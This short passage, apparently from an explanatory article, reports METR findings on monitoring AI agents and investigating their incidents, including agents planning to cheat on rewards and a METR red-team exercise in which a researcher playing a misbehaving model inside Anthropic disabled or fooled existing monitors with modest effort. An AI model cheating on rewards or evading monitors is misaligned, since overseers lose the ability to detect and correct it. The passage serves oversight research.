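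METR's findings support much the same priority for companies that build general-purpose agents, and also make a strong case for monitoring. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch the agent planning to cheat, as long as developers do not train it to make its reasoning look harmless. But a METR researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so a company might first pay to extend its monitoring.

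METR also wants independent investigators to study the worst incidents. They would rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the misconduct disappears. This could take months, but it could show which rewards taught a model to cheat. Investigators can't learn that from a count of incidents or a measure of consistency.
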